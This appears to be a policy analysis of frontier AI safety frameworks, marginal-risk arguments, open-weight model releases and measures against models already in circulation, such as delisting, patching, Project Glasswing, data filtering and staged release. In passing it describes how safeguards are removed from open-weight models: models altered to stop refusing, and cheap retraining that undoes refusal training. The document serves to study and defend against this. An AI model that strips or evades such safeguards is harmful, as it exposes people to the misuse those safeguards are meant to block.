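Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published similar wording in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April, six months after Anthropic's change. Anthropic may have influenced them, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that many companies were writing frameworks at the time, following an international AI summit in Seoul.

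Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. It also said that government action had been slow and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

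The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to keep at least its existing safeguards against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, describes this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

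The two policies might lead to similar decisions if Anthropic knew exactly what its competitors were doing, but it often won't know. Doubt about competitors was a reason to keep the strong safeguards under the old policy, but it is a reason not to add them under the new one.

### Anthropic's rules for decisions based on marginal risk

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers.

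If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe any benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small marginal risk is a major reason for the decision, the board and a second oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report.

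These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly or casually, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic may accept. OpenAI's clause at least requires the company to stay more protective than the competitor.

An appendix adds three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, probably because AI is automating the research.

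| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
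| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not commit to doing so. The promise in the middle row no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If Anthropic has five competitors with highly capable models, and each independently has a 90% chance of being able to show that its risks are contained, the chance that all five can do so is 59%.

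Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead also lasts only as long as the lead does. If Anthropic is three months ahead and competitors keep advancing, the promise expires after about three months, whether or not the safeguards are ready.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI may soon replace its clause. On August 18, 2026, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By then it had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to update its rules before any model reached that level.

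OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and the company released the model two days later. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It mentioned that a framework to codify such practices was in preparation. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework by early December.

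The existing clause allows weaker safeguards even for Critical models, but OpenAI significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before releasing Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it worries about a careful developer pausing while others go ahead without strong safeguards, but that this has not yet happened. If OpenAI uses its clause, it must publicly acknowledge the change, so any use should be visible. It would be harder to notice if OpenAI's committee had accepted a weaker safeguard because of the baseline risk from competitors.

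### Checking a competitor's safeguards

To use one of these clauses properly, a company has to establish that another developer's model is as dangerous as its own, that the other model has weaker safeguards, and that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. GovAI sees problems with all three judgements.

A company may overestimate how capable another developer's model is because it relies on public claims, which can exaggerate performance or come from tests that aren't comparable. It may also underestimate that model's safeguards, because developers keep some of them confidential and testers can't detect every precaution from the model's behavior. Two companies can achieve the same protection by different methods. GovAI adds that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

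Each of these mistakes makes weaker safeguards easier to justify, and a company under commercial pressure has reason not to look for them. If a company has an independent 80% chance of being right on each of the three points, it has only a 51% chance of being right on all of them.

GovAI notes that companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which could help them compare their models. Companies could also download an open-weight model and test it themselves, so claims about open-weight models are easier to check than claims about closed ones. But these tests don't show how many users blocked by one model's safeguards would switch to another model.

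Using such a clause might also expose a company to lawsuits. GovAI argues that a company that recognises a risk, adds safeguards and later weakens them will struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI's public acknowledgement would be useful to outsiders but might help someone suing the company.

### The race to the bottom

GovAI's warning that the least responsible company would set the standard for everyone applies even if companies have perfect information. Suppose four companies have equally capable models, whose safeguards block 95%, 90%, 85% and 40% of attempts at misuse. If the three more careful companies all weaken their safeguards to block only 45%, each is still more protective than the least careful one.

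Attackers who already choose the least guarded model gain almost nothing from this. But if people use whichever model they happen to have, and are spread evenly over the four, the safeguards block 44% of their attempts instead of 78%. Accidents would also cause more harm if the companies weakened safeguards that protect ordinary users too.

OpenAI included the condition about staying more protective to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition sets a minimum level of protection, but that minimum drops whenever the least careful company weakens its safeguards. The clause also has no provision for restoring OpenAI's safeguards if the competitor improves its own.

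Outsiders may find a gradual decline hard to detect without an explicit limit on risk to measure later changes against. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

Anthropic replies that acting alone could make things worse. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. GovAI and Anthropic agree that the least careful company can decide the outcome, but GovAI fears that others will copy that company's safeguards, while Anthropic fears that the company will take the lead in developing the technology.

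Anthropic's argument is much stronger for pauses than for ordinary safeguards. A company that stops training for a year may fall far behind, but a filter that blocks questions about weapons puts it at much less of a disadvantage. Anthropic says it acted alone, and at reasonable cost, when it added its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

Other safeguards are more of a burden. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing power they need. With the same computing budget, a developer that monitors its runs this way could do about a sixth less training than one that doesn't. That is a real disadvantage, but a much smaller one than pausing would be.

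A company's example can also encourage others to improve. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons.

### GovAI's mixed verdict on Anthropic's rewrite

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3, mainly because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding the new transparency measures.

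Williams and Freund's view became more positive after a closer look. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the 2024 exception had already made the commitment conditional. Keeping that exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They therefore preferred that Anthropic admit the problem openly, issue regular risk reports and publish safety goals. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards.

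They still thought the policy relied too much on Anthropic's assessment of itself. They thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. They also argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react.

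### The European transport rule

Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually to raise standards. For example, the European transport rule described earlier, known as GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art.

Suppose three signalling systems cause one, two and four accidents a year on similar railway lines. Under GAMAB, a new system may cause no more than one accident a year, and if it causes only 0.8, that becomes the limit for the next system. Under OpenAI's condition on staying more protective, the new system would only have to cause fewer than four. If someone then introduced one that caused six, the limit would rise to just under six.

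GovAI finds it hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer or airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. But it finds a partial precedent in research on dangerous viruses, where regulators may regard the added risk from one more laboratory as fairly low if several already work with the same virus. Those laboratories, however, work under strict supervision.

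### What laws and governments allow

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. GovAI finds it unclear whether the Act lets companies measure their risk against competitors. The code appears to allow comparisons with open-weight models for security against theft, but it is less clear about safeguards against harmful behaviour or misuse.

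It makes sense to treat safeguards against theft differently from safeguards against misuse. Someone capable of stealing a closed model's weights can almost certainly download and run an open-weight model. If the open-weight model is at least as capable, theft gives the attacker little new capability. Safeguards against misuse also stop people who might never find the open-weight model or manage to run it.

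California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A company that weakens a safeguard under an exception in its own framework could argue that it has followed the framework, so broad exceptions may leave the state with less to enforce.

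However, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its version in May, covering the California law and the European code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. A change that a company's voluntary policy permits could still conflict with its promises in the legal document.

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used marginal risk to consider how the government should treat open-weight models, comparing their risks with those of closed models and other technologies. It did not want open models to face stricter rules than equally risky alternatives. This is an argument against pointless restrictions, but it doesn't follow that a developer may weaken safeguards that still work.

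### A framework from the open-weight side

In November 2026, the Chinese developer Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework for developers of open-weight models. Under the framework, only models that surpass the best closed ones need the most intensive testing, which includes an outside audit, while models well below them need only light checks.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because developers cannot monitor or withdraw released weights.

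The framework then sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green model openly if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards. They should restrict access to a yellow model or release it in stages, and suspend the release of a red one. If they discover only after release that a model is red, they can't withdraw it and must rely on measures elsewhere, such as controls on hosting sites.

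Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners for testing, then to other users through its own service, and finally as public weights. This gave defenders some time to prepare. But once the weights were public, the main remaining protection was the model's safety training, which simple techniques often bypassed in the Anthropic tests described earlier.

The framework recommends that developers periodically review whether many small increases in risk call for a stricter threshold. This review is particularly important because open and closed developers may use each other's models as the baseline. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one, and the closed model's developer weakens its safeguards because attackers have an alternative. The next open-weight developer then compares its model with a closed model that helps attackers more than before, so its release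 seems to add less risk. Each company can call its decision a small change even as both models become easier to misuse. Comparing both with models from a fixed date, as Anthropic does with those of 2023, would show the total increase in risk.

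## Measures that reach models already in circulation

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot change the copies people have downloaded. But hosting sites and cloud companies can make those copies harder to find or run, and defenders can fix the weaknesses that attackers would use the models to exploit. Developers can also make their next release less dangerous, though that does not affect existing copies.

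### Removing models from hosting sites

When a hosting site deletes a model or hides it from searches, this affects people who would have downloaded it there later, but not people who already have it.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), counted 3,471 language models on Hugging Face that users had altered to stop them refusing requests. Other users had repackaged each model 2.4 times on average, in compressed forms that run on ordinary computers. Deleting the original therefore often leaves copies under other accounts and on other sites. But three accounts had made about half of the compressed copies. One of them, which had made 11%, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. A site could therefore remove many copies by acting against a few accounts, at least until other users started making them.

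*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) identified 23,947 image models advertised for uses that the main hosting sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. About 41% had copies on more than one site, and about 12% remained available through an archive site after their original hosts had banned them. A search for available models misses those that bans removed completely, so the 12% is not the failure rate of bans.

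Civitai's ban on models that imitate real people gives a better idea of how much a ban removes. According to 404 Media, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models in 2025, about ten times as many as users had copied to Hugging Face by then. Users may have moved some of the others elsewhere, and they were still uploading more. The copies on Hugging Face were also harder to find, because uploaders gave them generic names such as "Test model" and users had to look them up on a separate website.

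Civitai's advance announcement gave users time to copy the models, much as the debate over the 1994 assault weapons ban gave gun makers time to increase production. Payment processors pressured Civitai to act, but they can't put that pressure on a site that takes no payments.

Hosting sites don't always enforce their own rules. Hugging Face left some prohibited deepfake models online for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them (*Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025). In July 2026, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to the company citing a test by the watchdog AI Forensics, in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools on the site undressed a clothed woman in a photograph. These tools run in a web browser, so people can use them without downloading a model. Harmful models therefore persist on Hugging Face partly because the company has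 failed to act, and stricter enforcement might achieve more than past efforts suggest.

### Cloud providers and the argument over bans

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a government can effectively ban a dangerous open-weight model. Attackers would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would drive the model underground, where ordinary companies and users would not want to look for it.

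MacCarthy also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who holds the opposing view. Peng argues that copies spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would still download the model. MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts are a problem and proposes that the United States and China cooperate against the most dangerous models.

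The case for a ban is strongest for the largest models, because few people own the dozens of graphics cards needed to run one. But 41% of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found have 3–8 billion parameters, a size that often runs on a laptop, so a cloud provider's refusal to host them doesn't stop people from using them. A provider can also stop offering a model as a service more easily than it can check what its customers run on rented machines.

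Some businesses openly sell access to altered models. A court can fine a company or shut it down much more easily than it can find a file on someone's disk, so a ban could at least end this trade in countries that enforced it.

### Whom added friction deters

Delisting a model or banning it from cloud services can lower q, the share of blocked users who switch to an unguarded model, even though the delisted or banned model remains just as capable. In the earlier example, once an unguarded model had caught up, lowering q from 90% to 70% tripled the value of a safeguard on a closed model.

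The best evidence that friction matters comes from software developers. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as a popular tool for downloading and running models with a single command matured, but the supply of altered models didn't jump until November. This suggests convenience drives use more than supply does, although models also improved in that period, and criminals may not publish their code.

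Like safeguards, friction should therefore deter casual users more than a professional team planning an attack. A legal ban would probably deter law-abiding companies most of all, but few of them would have misused the model, so the ban is mainly a burden on them. However, if the model harms people who use it honestly, for instance by writing insecure code, every company that stops using it reduces the harm.

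### Defences that work whichever model an attacker uses

Suppose a defence outside the models reduces the harm from every attack by a quarter. A criminal who would have done 20 units of harm a month with an unguarded closed model now does 15, and cannot avoid the defence by switching to another model.

The safeguard from the earlier example blocks 90% of attempts on the closed model, and 70% of blocked users switch models. With that safeguard in place, the outside defence prevents another 3.7 units of harm while the best open-weight model is weaker, and 4.3 units once that model has caught up. Outside defences therefore become more valuable as old models make safeguards on new ones less effective.

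A software patch is one such defence, because it closes a flaw to every attacker, whichever model they use. But it protects only the machines that have installed it, and attackers can search for those that haven't, as the botnet operators did. Patching is therefore limited by the unpatched software still in use rather than by the old models still in circulation.

Another defence is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs physical material as well as instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious orders, whether the customer got help from an AI model, a textbook or nobody. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call for more rigorous screening. Substitution is a problem here too, since a customer refused by one company can try another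 that doesn't screen. This is a reason to make screening mandatory, an option that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* mentions. Biological attacks are so rare that it is hard to measure how many the screening prevents.

Online platforms can also look for phishing messages or abusive images, whatever produced them. Detectors that rely on watermarks (hidden signals in AI-generated content) are less useful, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the watermark out. But open weights can also help with detection. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI adapted from gpt-oss to classify content under a written policy.

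Rare abuse is hard to detect without false alarms. Suppose one upload in 10,000 is abusive, and a detector catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of harmless uploads. Out of a million uploads, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags about 10,000, so people still have to review the results. Platforms also cannot detect what people share elsewhere, and an image may harm a victim before anyone removes it.

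### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, to give these defenders time to prepare during the capability lag. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme, explains that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that many developers would soon have similar models. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

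Some organisations quickly fixed their own code. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, was harder to fix. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and by May 22 had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security commentator Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic said it was following the industry's usual practice of keeping flaws secret until users have had time to update.

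The table counts flaws of all severities in open-source software. The May figure for fixes comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the later figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 97 |
| September 8 | 26,153 | 202 |
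| November 2 | 37,966 | 217 |

Fixes slowed from about seven a week to two, and by November they covered only 0.6% of the possible flaws. That percentage makes the result look worse than it was, because Anthropic had not yet checked or reported most of its findings. Figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) imply that maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports.

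Even 4% may be too low, because the count leaves out fixes that Anthropic's partners made to their own software. VulnCheck, which sells security services, also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as Anthropic had marked as fixed. Anthropic labelled more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and other people may already have fixed some of those.

Anthropic's main difficulty was checking the findings. According to Poireault, it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 by October. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. It launched a tool that lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

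Outside reviewers mostly agreed that Mythos was a real advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 major organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

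The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The September count came a few weeks after Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. By then, defenders had found many more flaws than they had fixed. The earlier example of a head start assumed that defenders reduce the possible harm by 10% a month, and so prevent 41% of the total in five months. If they manage only 2% a month, they prevent about 10% in the same time. For open-source software at least, more people to check reports and write patches might have helped more than a better model for finding flaws.

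### Filtering training data

Developers can make future open-weight models less dangerous by leaving some material out of their training data. Users can easily undo refusal training because the knowledge is still in the model. If the model never learned the material, someone would have to train it on that material first.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford filtered documents containing dangerous knowledge about biological threats out of training data, trained language models on the rest, and then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering could be over ten times more effective at resisting this retraining than defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. An Anthropic experiment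 that year also reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

The best defences added after training fail within several hundred steps of retraining. Models trained on filtered data can resist thousands of steps, but this tenfold improvement may still not stop an attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training material, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

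Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. OpenAI researchers applied one version to gpt-oss and found it ineffective. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. That is a serious limitation because cyberattacks were the main concern about both Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

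A filtered model can also use dangerous material that someone gives it. In the biological experiment, a model without the relevant knowledge could still answer questions when the researchers supplied a text containing the answer. More recently, researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model, so that the developer can withhold those parts at release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that this has worked only at small scale so far.

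### Releasing a model in stages

The AI company Thinking Machines proposes giving people access to a powerful model gradually. The developer might first let selected defenders use the model through its service to fix weaknesses. It might then let them train customised versions on its servers, give selected safety researchers deeper access, and open a monitored service to the public. It would release the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported it. Until then, it could still withdraw access.

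Thinking Machines tested its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, by training versions that complied with harmful requests. These versions were about as capable as existing open-weight models on dangerous tasks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk relative to a post-AI baseline, which includes the risk from existing open-weight models.

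Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users, for approved purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiered release. Such limits would keep many of the benefits of open weights, but a single verified user could leak a model to everyone.

As with Project Glasswing, the value of a staged release depends on how much defenders fix in the time it gives them. Another developer can cut that time short by releasing an equally capable model all at once.

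Filtering and staged release can keep the stock of open-weight models from becoming more dangerous, but they leave existing copies unchanged. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers who withdraw a harmful model should offer a safer replacement, to make the old one obsolete sooner. Honest users might well switch, but people who want the harmful abilities have a reason to keep the old model, as the history of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows.

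### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Reach | Delay | Reversibility | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting | New downloads from one site | None once the site acts, but it may take months to act | Easy to reverse; users can also upload the model again | Moderate on availability, weak on harm |
| Refusal by cloud providers | People who need rented hardware or a hosted model | Depends on company policy or a new law | Easy to reverse | Weak; mostly argument |
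| Patching software | Every attacker, but only on updated machines | About two weeks to write a patch for a serious flaw; some machines never get it | Owners rarely undo a patch | Strong for a single flaw, mixed for Glasswing |
| Screening DNA orders | Customers of companies that screen | None for new orders once checks are in place | A company can stop screening | Plausible, but hard to measure |
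| Detecting harmful content | Content on monitored services | Often acts only after someone has shared the content | Platforms can restore content removed by mistake | Limited; private sharing is hard to observe |
| Filtering training data | Future models | Until the next model | Users can undo some of it by retraining | Promising for biology, uncertain for cybersecurity |
| Staged release | Future models | Starts before the weights are public | Reversible until the weights are public | One major test of early access for defenders, with mixed results |

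Cloud providers can stop people from running copies they already have by refusing to serve them, but only if those people need rented hardware. Patching, DNA screening and content detection limit what attackers can do with a copy wherever they run it. These measures also put much of the work on people and organizations that did not release the models, such as volunteer programmers, DNA companies and online platforms. Model developers could take on more of this work. Anthropic paid for a great deal of scanning, for example, but open-source maintainers also needed time and help to deal with what the scanning found.
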